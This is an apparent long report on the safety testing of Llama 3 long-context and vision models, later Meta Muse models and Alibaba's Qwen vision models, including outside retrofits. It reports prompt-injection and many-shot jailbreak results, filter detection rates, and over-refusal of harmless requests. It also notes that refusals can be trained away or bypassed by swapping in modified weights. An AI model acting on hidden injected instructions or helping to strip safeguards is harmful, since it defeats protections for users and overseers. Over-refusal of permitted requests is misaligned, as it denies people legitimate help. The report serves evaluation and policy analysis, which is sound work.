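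Meta tested the 405B model both alone and with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters inputs and outputs, and compared it with two unnamed competitors. The 405B model did better than one competitor on every measure in both tests. It was significantly safer than the other but refused more harmless requests. Since the many-shot test had no harmless prompts, Meta's claim that the defence caused little or no rise in false refusals must be based on other tests.

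This was a clear advance on Llama 2 Long, for which Meta had reported only a manual check in one paragraph. But the published charts show only the 405B model, while Gradient, an outside developer, had extended the 8B and 70B. Meta's own experiments suggest that model size matters. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B to become comparably safe, and Meta found it harder to reduce violations in smaller models without also causing needless refusals. Meta may well have tested the smaller models on long inputs, but the 405B results are poor evidence of how safe those models are.

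The defence also came too late for Gradient's versions, which were built from the April weights. Meta described it for Llama 3.1, whose weights appeared in July. The April model card mentions no training against many-shot attacks, and there was less reason to do any for a model with an 8,192-token window. People who had downloaded a Gradient model could get Llama 3.1's protection only by switching to it, and some had a reason not to, because Gradient's windows were up to 32 times as long as Llama 3.1's.

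Outsiders also cannot reproduce these figures. Meta acknowledges this and gives it as the reason for not naming the competitors. Researchers could run their own many-shot attacks on the released weights, but they could not tell whether a different result came from the model or from different prompts.

Meta also measured prompt injection, which Xiong and colleagues had called a particular danger of long contexts. The attacks succeeded against the 405B model 21.7% of the time. On average, Llama 3 was more susceptible than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro but less susceptible than Mistral's Mixtral models. Meta does not report how the success rate changes with the length of the input.

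Meta released Prompt Guard, a small filter that helps developers detect prompt injections. It caught 99.5% of injections in a test set resembling its training data, but only 71.4% in a separate set where the instructions were hidden in third-party material. Long documents mainly pose the risk of such hidden instructions. Like Llama Guard, the filter works only for people who choose to run it.

### Two uplift studies

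Meta ran two uplift studies to test whether the model as a whole made people more dangerous, and neither measured what the longer context window added. In the hacking study, 62 volunteers attempted attacks first without the 405B model and then with it, and Meta found no significant improvement in the number of phases they completed. The study had no group using the same model with an 8,000-token window, so it could not isolate the effect of longer context.

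The study on chemical and biological weapons was more careful because it had a control group. Teams of two had six hours to produce a plan covering every stage from acquiring a harmful agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The teams with Llama 3 could also use it to search the web, run code and draw on a library of several hundred relevant scientific papers.

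Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan on scientific accuracy, detail, and the likelihood of avoiding detection and of succeeding. They used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds, to reduce individual bias. Meta had run a preliminary study to work out how many participants it needed. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or in separate analyses by model (70B and 405B) and by type of scenario (chemical and biological). It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk in this area.

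Meta does not report the number of teams or the size of the differences between them, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study could have missed. It also does not say whether the participants' model refused harmful requests. This matters for an open-weight model because determined users can remove the refusals with further training.

This study came closer than the other to testing long context, because scientific papers are long and the teams had hundreds of them. But the model accessed them through retrieval, which searches a collection for relevant passages and puts only those into the input. A model with a short window can also work this way. The study compared the internet alone with the internet plus a set of tools, so its results don't show how much the 128,000-token window contributed.

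The study's null result is some evidence against a large advantage from a longer window, since such an advantage would probably have led the teams with Llama 3 to write better plans overall. That reasoning applies to the 70B and 405B models at Meta's context length, but not to a million-token window, which can hold dozens of papers at once. However, the 8B model that most of Gradient's users downloaded was also much less capable than the models in the study.

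### Outsiders extend Llama 3.1

Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (July 2024) presented the 128,000-token window as one of the main improvements. Meta praised several things people had built with earlier models, including a study assistant and a model for clinical decisions, but did not mention Gradient's long-context version or any other. It wrote that it looked forward to what the community would do with the increased length. Meta had again invited people to build on its models without discussing in its documents what would happen if they lengthened the window further.

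The most ambitious extension of Llama 3.1's context window is UltraLong, which Nvidia built from the 8B chat version. In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) describe three models with windows of 1, 2 and 4 million tokens. They used a training set of only 1 billion tokens, enough for about 250 inputs of the maximum length. The longest window is 32 times the length of Meta's and about as long as the longest that Gradient had given the older Llama 3.

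Nvidia rescaled the rotations with YaRN and then departed from Meta's recipe in two ways. When several documents share one long training sequence, Meta uses a mask to stop tokens in one document from attending to another, and had found this important for very long sequences. Xu and colleagues removed the mask and marked the boundaries with special tokens, which they say helped the model adapt faster. They also used only short examples for the instruction training that followed, even though Meta had seen long-context ability deteriorate with such data. To avoid this, they stopped early, after 480 steps for the 1-million-token model and about 150 for each of the others, which was enough to restore general abilities without losing the longer context.

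The finished models found every hidden item in the needle test, and Nvidia reports that they remained competitive on standard benchmarks. Its announcement includes no safety results. Unlike Gradient, Nvidia started from weights that Meta had trained to resist many-shot attacks, so UltraLong may have inherited some of that resistance. But two further rounds of training changed those weights, and the new windows fit far more than the 256 demonstrations that Meta mentions.

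## Llama 3.2 Vision

On 25 September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision, its first Llama models that accept images as well as text. The models come in two sizes, 11B and 90B, and each adds vision components to a Llama 3.1 text model. Developers outside Meta had by then been adding such components to Llama 3 for about five months.

In June 2024, before Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta released key parts of Chameleon for download under a research-only licence (Meta, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, 2024). Chameleon is a family of models that process images and text together. It was a separate line of research from Llama, so anyone who wanted a Llama model that could process images still needed a community version.

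### Vision models that outsiders built on Llama 3

The LLaVA recipe from 2023 worked on Llama 3 almost unchanged. By the end of April 2024, the developers of XTuner, a training toolkit, had published a LLaVA-style version of the 8B chat model. On 10 May the LLaVA team released new LLaVA-NeXT models, one built on Llama 3 8B. In July the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a 76B vision model based on a community-refined version of Llama 3 70B.

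LLaVA-NeXT connects a CLIP encoder to the language model through a two-layer projector and cuts larger images into tiles so that small print stays legible. The team first trained the projector on 558,000 captioned images, then trained the whole model on about 750,000 examples, mostly questions and answers about pictures.

OpenBMB, a group of researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, released MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 on 20 May. They wanted a vision model small enough for a phone. They combined the 8B chat model with SigLIP, a 400-million-parameter encoder from Google. Their adapter uses cross-attention to condense each image tile into 96 vectors, which join the text in the input sequence. LLaVA needs 576 vectors per tile, so MiniCPM leaves much more of Llama 3's 8,192-token window free. The group trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs and updated all the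 weights in the later stages.

Two common benchmarks show how close these models came to Meta's. MMMU consists of college-level questions with pictures, and DocVQA of questions about scanned documents. The figures are percentages, as each developer reported them:

| Model | Date in 2024 | MMMU | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT on Llama 3 8B | May | 41.7 | 78.2 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | May | 45.8 | 84.8 |
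| Meta's experimental 8B vision model | July | 49.6 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | September | 50.7 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | September | 60.3 | 90.1 |

Meta's MMMU figures come from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, which can raise the score, so the smaller gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better. On document tasks, MiniCPM scored about the same as the model Meta was still developing two months later.

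The two groups published little about safety. OpenBMB used preference training to make its model more "trustworthy", meaning less likely to describe objects that are not in the picture. It reported such errors in 10.3% of answers on one test, compared with 13.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. The test measures accuracy, not responses to harmful requests, which the model card addresses with a disclaimer of liability. Both groups started from Meta's chat model, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and then retrained the weights that produce those refusals.

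### How Meta built its version

Meta described its method for adding vision in July 2024 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, as a series of experiments. The released Llama 3.2 Vision models appear to have followed that method closely, since Meta describes the same kind of adapter and the same amount of image data in their model card.

The first component, the vision encoder, began as a network of 630 million parameters that Meta trained on 2.5 billion image-text pairs in five passes. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches. Encoders trained to match whole images to captions tend to lose information about where things are, so Meta also uses the outputs of five intermediate layers. Combined with the final layer's output, these give 7,680 numbers for each patch. Eight additional layers, which Meta trained along with the adapter, bring the encoder to 850 million parameters.

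The adapter consists of cross-attention layers, one after every fourth layer of the language model. It adds eight layers to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32, and 20 to the 70B model, which has 80. The released models have 10.6 and 88.8 billion parameters in total, so vision adds about 2.6 billion to the smaller model and 18 billion to the larger. In the 405B experiment, the cross-attention layers alone had about 100 billion parameters.

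Meta then trained the encoder and the adapter on 6 billion image-text pairs while the language model stayed frozen. It shrank each image to fit into at most four tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and processed 16,384 pairs per step, or about 366,000 steps for one pass. A second stage, called annealing, used higher resolution and about 500 million better examples. About 350 million were pairs with richer captions. The rest included images with marked objects, screenshots paired with the code that produced them, and computer-generated charts, tables and equations.

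Up to this point, Meta had used the base language model, which only continues text. It now replaced those weights with the instruction-tuned ones and left the adapter unchanged. This works because instruction tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so an adapter that fits one version roughly fits the other. Meta then fine-tuned the model on conversations about images, again with the language weights frozen. The examples came from academic datasets, human annotators and language models. To get the final model, Meta averaged the weights of the best several training runs.

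The last step was preference training. Annotators compared pairs of answers, and Meta used direct preference optimisation to adjust the weights so that the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. To get more pairs, Meta had a language model insert small errors into good answers, such as a changed object or a wrong sum, and used these as the rejected answers. It also generated many explanations for questions with known answers, kept those that reached the right result, and finished with a very small set of examples that people or its best models had checked.

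Meta gives the computing time for each stage in hours on H100 processors:

| Stage | 11B | 90B |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 6 billion pairs | 147,000 | 885,000 |
| Annealing | 98,000 | 885,000 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 896 | 3,072 |
| Preference training | 224 | 2,048 |

Training took 2.02 million GPU hours in total. Adding vision to the smaller model took about a fifth of the GPU time Meta had spent training the original Llama 3 8B. The last two stages, where a model normally learns which requests to refuse, took less than half a percent of the time for both model sizes. The stages that shape a model's behaviour therefore need little computation, whether Meta runs them or someone else redoes them. Fine-tuning is always short compared with earlier training, so the small share does not indicate neglect.

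### What the frozen text weights protect

The text scores suggest that Meta did leave the language model unchanged. The card lists four text benchmarks for each size, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and multilingual reasoning. All eight scores match, to the decimal, those Meta published for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Either the models behave identically on text, or Meta was so sure they would that it copied the old results.

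For requests without an image, the model skips the new layers, so Meta's earlier safety tests on text still apply.

When a request includes an image, the adapter adds information from the picture to the vectors that represent the text after every fourth layer. The next four frozen layers then work on altered vectors of a kind that never occurred during safety training. Suppose that someone uploads a photograph of a bomb and asks how to build "this". The words alone are harmless, so the language model can apply what it learned about refusing only if the adapter turns the photograph into something sufficiently like the vectors that the word "bomb" would have produced. Training on captions encourages that resemblance but does not guarantee it.

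Text inside images raises a related problem, because a harmful request can arrive as a screenshot. To make its models read such text, Meta extracted the writing from training images and added it to the captions. For fine-tuning, it also turned written questions into images so that the model would learn to answer questions that appeared only in an image. The technique would work equally well for teaching refusals, since Meta could have turned its collection of harmful text prompts into images too. Meta describes the technique in terms of reading and reasoning, and it is unclear whether it also used it for safety data.

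Llama 3.2 Vision officially supports eight languages for text but only English for images, and Meta removed image-text pairs with non-English captions from the training data. A question in Hindi about a photograph is therefore outside the supported uses, although the model can still answer it.

Separate components are also easy to recombine, so the frozen design preserves Meta's safety training only for people who keep Meta's language weights. Meta's own training depended on swapping one set of language weights for another under the same adapter. Someone who had removed the refusals from Llama 3.1 8B could probably swap the modified weights into the released 11B model and get an uncensored vision model without any image training.

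### Safety work on images

Much of Meta's published safety work on images concerned the training data. Meta scanned all training images for child sexual abuse material, using software that recognises known images and its own classifiers. Another system removed image-text pairs with sexual or violent content. Meta also blurred the faces in every training image. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta says it believes that reducing unsafe material makes the final model safer without making it less helpful, but the passage contains no comparison between models trained with and without the filters.

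The blurring is probably the precaution that most distinguishes official versions from community ones. A model that has never seen a clear face next to a name should be bad at identifying people. Community retrofits use encoders from elsewhere, such as CLIP, which learned from unblurred faces. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP picked the right name for 59% of celebrity photographs when choosing among 100 people. An outsider who attaches CLIP to a Llama model gets everything CLIP has learned, including this knowledge of faces, and Meta has no influence over it.

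The July paper's section on vision has one sentence about attacks on the finished model. Meta tested the model with prompts that people had written to go with an attached image. The sentence doesn't include the number of prompts or the results.

The card for the September release has a long safety section, much of it general. Its statements on specific risks differ in how much they have to do with images:

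| Risk | What Meta reports for Llama 3.2 Vision | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people in photographs | dedicated evaluations and mitigations | none |
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | additional targeted evaluations; increased scientific capability "unlikely" | none |
| Child safety | expert testing, described for Llama 3 in general | none |
| Cyberattacks | no new study; results for Llama 3.1 still apply | none |
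| Other harmful content | adversarial test sets, run on models together with safety filters | none |

The model card gives figures only for computing time, emissions and performance, not for its safety claims. A developer who wants to know how often the 11B model answers harmful questions about photographs has to test it.

Meta's statement on weapons rightly considers what image understanding adds to the scientific capabilities of Llama 3.1, and concludes that an increase was unlikely. But the uplift testing it cites used Llama 3.1, which cannot take images. For the vision models, the card mentions only "targeted evaluations" and reports no uplift study that used images. It does not specify whether people took part in these evaluations, which images the model was given, or how large an effect the evaluations could have detected.

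Meta argues that vision is "not generally germane" to cyberattacks, so the older tests suffice. That was reasonable in September 2024, since attackers mostly work with text. The argument is much weaker now, because two years later Meta was advertising a small open-weight model partly on its ability to read screenshots and operate a computer.

The only image-related safety result with figures is for Llama Guard 3 Vision, a filter that Meta made by training a version of the 11B model to classify whether a conversation about an image falls into one of 13 categories of harm. It can check either the user's request together with the image or another model's answer. On Meta's internal test set, it caught 62% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. For answers, it caught 92% of harmful ones and wrongly flagged under 2% of harmless ones.

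The difference makes sense because an answer containing instructions for a weapon is easier to recognise as harmful than an ambiguous question about a picture, which may be innocent. A developer who checks only requests would miss more than a third of the harmful ones, so the filter is most useful for checking answers. These figures don't measure how often Llama 3.2 Vision would comply without the filter. Outsiders can run the filter with their own vision models, and it may be the part of the release that helped community retrofits most.

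### Why developers in the European Union got no licence

The Llama 3.2 licence normally grants everyone the right to use, copy and modify the models. For the multimodal models, the acceptable use policy withholds this right from individuals who live in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use a product that contains these models if someone else built it.

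The clause includes no explanation, but in July 2024, two months before the release, Meta told the news site Axios that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta's concern was whether data protection law allowed it to train on European users' posts, not whether the models were too dangerous for Europeans to have.

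If the exclusion changed anyone's behaviour, it pushed them towards retrofits with less safety work behind them. The licence for the April text models has no such clause, so a developer in Berlin could legally add a vision encoder to Llama 3 8B and publish the result, but could not use the official version, with its blurred faces and Meta's safety training. The clause also covers the safety filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, because it is a multimodal Llama 3.2 model.

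Another clause bans attempts to "enable functionality disabled by Meta". This more naturally applies to someone who tries to restore an ability that Meta removed on purpose, such as recognising faces, than to someone who adds vision to a text model. The clause stands next to a ban on removing safety measures, and Meta expressly allows people to modify the models. Llama 3 also lacked vision because Meta had not built it yet, rather than because Meta had disabled it.

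### Whether Meta had anticipated the retrofits

Meta promised multimodality with the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, before most of the community versions existed. In July it described vision models that were unfinished but already scored well. The dates therefore do not suggest that LLaVA-NeXT or MiniCPM prompted Llama 3.2 Vision. Training an adapter on 6 billion pairs also takes long preparation. The September release did not include the 405B vision model that Meta had described in July, which scored 64.5% on MMMU.

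There is much less evidence that Meta acknowledged outsiders' work. In its account of the vision experiments, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites ViP-LLaVA, a descendant of LLaVA, for a finding about image encoders, so Meta's researchers knew of the family of models that outsiders had been building on earlier Llamas. But neither that account nor the Llama 3.2 model card mentions any outside vision model built on Llama 3, or discusses the safety implications of someone building one.

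Whether Meta tested for retrofits is the most interesting of the three questions, because its frozen design makes the answer unclear. Before it published the Llama 3.1 weights in July, Meta had already attached vision to those same weights and tested the combination on prompts with images. It had therefore literally assessed a text model with the new ability before releasing it, which it is not known to have done for any longer context window that outsiders had added. Bad results on the image prompts would also have warned Meta about the text weights.

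Meta's tests were a limited guide to what outsiders would do. Meta used its own encoder, with blurred faces and filtered data, and kept the language model frozen, whereas LLaVA-NeXT and MiniCPM used other encoders and retrained the language model. Those two had also started from the April weights, while the July paper's results are all for Llama 3.1. Meta published no results from these tests, so nobody planning a retrofit could learn from them.

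### Llama 4 and the Muse models

With Llama 4, Meta stopped adding vision after text training. It released two models on 5 April 2025, Scout and Maverick, both trained on text and images together from the start, so outsiders had no text-only Llama 4 to add vision to. Meta also gave the models context windows longer than most people could use, at 10 million tokens for Scout and 1 million for Maverick, although it had trained both on contexts of at most 256,000 tokens.

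The safety documents changed less than the architecture. The Llama 4 card again describes red-teaming and assessments of weapons and child safety, this time including conversations with several images, and again omits the scores. Meta published few figures on refusals, but it did report that Llama 4 refused under 2% of questions about contested political and social topics, down from 7% with Llama 3.3. The EU exclusion remained in place.

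Meta then turned to closed models and did not release a comparable general-purpose model with open weights for more than a year. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the release of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 as a partial return to the company's earlier approach. The 30B model is for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Its Apache 2.0 licence has no European exclusion.

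According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta trained Muse Glimmer on images as well as text from the start, connecting the two with a 1.8-billion-parameter encoder and a small projector. Meta froze the encoder and updated the language model during training, the reverse of its approach in Llama 3.2 Vision. An image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 tokens, and a large one becomes up to 4,096.

Many users get the model in separate parts because the compressed edition stores the language model and the encoder in different files. The language model handles only text until the user adds the 1.4-gigabyte encoder file. Someone could also pair the language model with another encoder after some training.

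Meta also left room for longer inputs. It trained the model on up to about 131,000 tokens and writes the context length with a plus sign. Three of every four layers use RoPE and attend only to the last 2,048 tokens. The remaining layers attend to the whole text but have no position signal of their own, so longer text doesn't produce unfamiliar RoPE angles. The report calls the model "extendable" for this reason, and Meta says it published the weights so that the community could "deploy, fine-tune, and extend the model". That comes closer to acknowledging longer community versions than anything in the Llama 3 release documents, but there is no sign that Meta tested the safety of an extended model.

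Meta published more safety figures for Muse Glimmer than for Llama 3.2 Vision. In a prompt injection test, hidden instructions succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. In a test of whether models disclose personal details inappropriately, Muse Glimmer's violation rate was 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Gemma and 53.4% for Qwen. Gemma also disclosed fewer of the details that it should have shared.

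Neither Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed edition, nor the main text of the technical report includes a violation rate for images. According to the card, the safety evaluations covered common applications, including visual question answering. They also covered the model together with additional safeguards, so a good result would not show how the model behaves without them.

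Meta assessed weapons risks with tests of knowledge instead of an uplift study. On VCT, which covers problems in virology laboratories, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0%, compared with 43.5% for Gemma, 33.7% for Qwen and 48.0% for Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model. Meta concluded that the model was unlikely to enable new threats because its abilities were about average for its size and below those of larger models that anyone could already download. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that those other models are not dangerous themselves. The original VCT includes questions with photographs. If Meta used them, this would be one of the few weapons-related tests of vision in any of these releases, but the card does not specify whether it did.

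Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's ratings on cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Muse Spark, the larger model it was trained from, without testing it separately, because Muse Glimmer is weaker overall. That inference is reasonable for capabilities, but it can't cover safeguards. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), the case for releasing Muse Spark in the company's own Meta AI service depended partly on "deployment safeguards", and a downloaded model doesn't include those.

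Meta addressed this difference when it released the larger model's weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. It accepts images, audio and video as well as text, as Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports. Meta gave it extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them independently, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026), and said it had passed the company's criteria for release. In the documents for Llama 3 and Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta had not treated modification by outsiders as a reason to train a model differently. The press reports of the launch give no test results on how well the extra training survives such modification.

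## Qwen's vision-language models

Alibaba released Qwen-7B, the first open-weight model in its Qwen family, in early August 2023 and a vision version, Qwen-VL, about three weeks later, which gave outsiders little chance to release one first. In each of the next four generations, outsiders released a vision version before Alibaba did. Since February 2026, Alibaba has built vision into its main open-weight models from the start.

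| Text models | Released | Early outside vision model | Alibaba's open-weight vision model | Who came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | August 2023 | none known before Qwen-VL | Qwen-VL, August 2023 | Alibaba |
| Qwen1.5 | February 2024 | LLaVA-NeXT, May 2024 | none | outsiders |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | LongVA, June 2024 | Qwen2-VL, August and September 2024 | outsiders |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | InternVL2.5, December 2024 | Qwen2.5-VL, January 2025 | outsiders |
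| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Keye-VL, June 2025 | Qwen3-VL, September and October 2025 | outsiders |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | not needed | the same models | Alibaba |

The outside models listed are well-known early examples, and smaller projects may have preceded them.

The LLaVA-NeXT release of May 2024 included a model built on Llama 3 and others built on the 72- and 110-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5. Alibaba's strongest vision models at the time, Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max, were available only as online services. Anyone who wanted a downloadable vision model based on Qwen1.5 had to use one from another developer.

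LongVA followed within weeks of Qwen2. Its developers first trained the 7B text model on long texts, which gave it a window of about 224,000 tokens, and then added vision with ordinary image data. The resulting model could take in long videos. LLaVA-OneVision and MiniCPM-V 2.6, both built on Qwen2, appeared in early August. Alibaba's own version, described in *Qwen2-VL* (2024), came in sizes of 2, 8 and 72 billion parameters. On MMMU, the test of college-level questions with pictures, the largest scored 64.5%, compared with 56.8% for the largest LLaVA-OneVision.

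By the next generation, that lead had almost disappeared. InternVL2.5-78B, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combined Qwen2.5's 72B chat model with the laboratory's own encoder. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares it with the company's own 72B model, which scored 70.2% on MMMU to InternVL's 70.1%. Of the 19 tests in the main table with scores for both models, InternVL did better on five.

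The outside versions probably did not prompt the official ones. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL, which it trained on 4.1 trillion tokens, only about seven weeks after InternVL2.5 came out. It had already said when it announced Qwen2 in June 2024 that it was extending the models to vision and audio.

### How Alibaba built Qwen-VL

*Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with three parts: a language model with 7.7 billion parameters, a vision encoder with 1.9 billion, and an adapter between them with 80 million. The vision encoder is ViT-bigG, a public version of CLIP.

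The adapter in Qwen-VL is a single cross-attention layer whose queries are 256 trained vectors, whereas Flamingo's cross-attention takes its queries from the text. Qwen-VL's adapter therefore turns every image into 256 vectors, which join the text in the input sequence. An image of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches, so the adapter compresses it fourfold. Bai and colleagues chose 256 after trying other numbers. Too few queries lost information, and both too few and too many slowed training.

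Training had three stages. In the first, Alibaba froze the language model and trained the encoder and adapter on 1.5 billion image-text pairs, using small images. In the second, it doubled the width and height of the images and trained all the weights on about 77 million examples of seven tasks, such as answering questions, locating objects and reading text. About 8 million of these examples were plain text, included to keep the model from forgetting how to handle language. In the third, Alibaba froze the encoder and trained the adapter and language model on 350,000 conversations to produce Qwen-VL-Chat.

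Alibaba built Qwen-VL on an unfinished version of Qwen-7B, not the one it released to the public, because it developed the two models at about the same time. The unfinished version scored 49.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and Qwen-VL scored 50.7% after its vision training. The released Qwen-7B scored 58.2%, so an outside developer who started from it would have had a better language model than Alibaba's vision team did.

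### From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL

Later versions dropped the fixed number of vectors per image. Qwen2.5-VL keeps an image close to its original size, merges each group of four neighbouring patches and feeds the result to a two-layer projector much like LLaVA-1.5's. A picture of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels becomes 1,600 tokens, whereas Qwen-VL would have shrunk it and produced 256. The higher resolution makes small print in documents much easier to read. Alibaba also trained the encoder for Qwen2.5-VL from scratch.

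For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba went back to an outside encoder, Google's SigLIP-2, and trained it further. It also changed how the encoder connects to the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes six sizes, the largest of which has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

The first change, DeepStack, lets Qwen3-VL use the output of intermediate encoder layers as well as the last one, as Llama 3.2 Vision does. The model takes vectors from three intermediate layers, converts each set with its own projector, and adds them to the existing image tokens inside the first three layers of the language model, so the image takes up no extra room in the context window. In a trial with a smaller model, DeepStack raised the average score on 11 tests from 74.7 to 76.0.

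The second change concerns position. Since Qwen2-VL, Alibaba has given each image token three positions (time, height and width) and divided among them the pairs of dimensions that RoPE rotates. For text, the three positions are equal, so the method works like ordinary RoPE. At first, each position got a block of adjacent pairs. Because each pair rotates more slowly than the one before it, each position got only a narrow range of speeds, which hurt performance on long videos. Qwen3-VL assigns the pairs to the three positions in turn, so each position has both fast and slow pairs.

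| Model and stage | Encoder | Connecting layers | Language model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, first stage | trained | trained | frozen | 1.5 billion pairs |
| Qwen-VL, second stage | trained | trained | trained | 77 million examples |
| Qwen-VL, conversations | frozen | trained | trained | 350,000 examples |
| Qwen3-VL, first stage | frozen | trained | frozen | 67 billion tokens |
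| Qwen3-VL, next three stages | trained | trained | trained | about 2.1 trillion tokens |

During the last three of these stages, the training sequences grew from 8,192 tokens to 262,144. Alibaba then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 1.2 million examples, a third of them plain text. Next, it trained the language model, using only text, to imitate a stronger one. It finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

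Alibaba reports that the imitation step clearly improved reasoning about images too, although it involved no images. Refusals learned from text might also carry over to images, which would help a developer who has only text examples of harmful requests. The same effect would equally help someone who wants to remove the refusals. Alibaba published no experiment on adding or removing refusals this way.

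### What happens to the text model

Alibaba retrained the language model in every Qwen vision-language version whose training it has described in detail, which Meta did not do for Llama 3.2 Vision. Earlier safety tests of the language model on text therefore do not automatically apply to Qwen's vision models.

The largest Qwen3-VL Instruct model beat the text-only Qwen3 model of July 2025 on five of 17 text benchmarks and did worse on the other 12. It scored lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (74.3% against 77.5%), but higher on the AIME mathematics competition (74.7% against 70.3%). The reasoning version beat its text-only counterpart on three of 22 benchmarks. Alibaba nevertheless writes that the flagship surpasses its text-only counterpart "on the majority of language benchmarks". That may be true of a comparison with the original Qwen3 from April, which these results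 leave out.

The differences in ability are mostly small. These benchmarks don't measure how often the retrained models refuse harmful text requests.

### Safety work on images

Alibaba's papers on Qwen-VL and Qwen3-VL contain no false refusal rates, uplift studies or violation rates for images, and there appear to be none for Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL either. The model cards mainly contain benchmark scores and instructions for running the models. Alibaba has probably tested more than it has published, because Chinese rules have required security assessments of public chatbots since August 2023. It also published rates of harmful answers for the text-only Qwen2.

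Most of what Alibaba describes is data filtering. For Qwen-VL, it cut 5 billion image-text pairs to 1.4 billion in eight listed steps, which removed very small images, emoji, overlong captions and the like. None of the steps targets violent, sexual or illegal material. Many of the pairs came from LAION-5B, a huge list of links to images on the web. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. It is unknown whether any of these were in the part Alibaba used. Meta, by contrast, says it scanned all its training images for such material.

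Alibaba's filters later became stricter. For both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, it discarded fine-tuning examples that could lead to harmful output. It also excluded "harmful or low-value" web pages from Qwen3-VL's training data, but the examples it gives are advertisements, promotional content and clickbait. Removing every fine-tuning example with a dangerous question can make a model less likely to refuse, because it also removes the examples in which the model declines.

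Meta blurred all faces, whereas Alibaba lists the identification of celebrities among the kinds of knowledge it trained Qwen2.5-VL on. The Qwen2-VL model card had described failing to recognise some well-known people as a limitation, and Alibaba advertises Qwen3-VL as able to recognise celebrities. A community retrofit with a CLIP encoder is therefore probably worse for privacy than the official Llama models, but not obviously worse than the official Qwen models.

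Alibaba says much less about refusal training. The fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-VL includes a subset of "security-related queries", but Alibaba doesn't give its size or any examples. The phrase may refer to computer security, but Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, so it could equally mean questions the model should refuse. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba says it rewarded the model for answers that were helpful, accurate and suitable in style, but doesn't mention rewarding it for declining harmful requests.

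This gap matters more because the two models started from different weights. Alibaba built Qwen2.5-VL from pre-trained weights, which presumably had not yet been trained to refuse anything, so it had to teach refusals during fine-tuning. InternVL2.5 started from Qwen's chat model and inherited whatever refusals Alibaba had already taught, although further training may have weakened them. The official version is therefore not necessarily safer, and Alibaba published nothing that would show which one is.

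The Qwen3-VL report lists three tests under the heading "Alignment". They measure whether a model describes things that are not in the picture, follows complicated instructions and holds a good conversation. On the first, HallusionBench, the largest reasoning model scored 66.7%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5. None of the three tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to build a bomb from a photograph of its parts.

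Alibaba also published no tests of dangerous capabilities, although it measured several abilities that such tests would cover. It trained Qwen3-VL on more than 60 million school and university exercises, and the largest model scored 80.6% on MMMU, compared with 84.2% for GPT-5. The 32B version completed 41% of the tasks in OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. This ability makes hidden instructions on a web page a practical danger, but there is no figure for how often such attacks succeed. Qwen3-VL also reads text in images in 39 languages, with over 70% accuracy in 32 of them, so a screenshot could contain a harmful request in any of these languages.

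In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a safety filter that outsiders can use. It processes only text, so it can check what a vision model writes about a picture but not the picture that goes with a request.

### What Alibaba knew about outside versions

Alibaba knew from the beginning that people add vision to other companies' text models, because its own researchers did it too. Bai and colleagues compare Qwen-VL with about 20 other general-purpose vision models, several of them built on LLaMA or its descendant Vicuna. One of the LLaMA-based models, mPLUG-DocOwl, came from another team at Alibaba.

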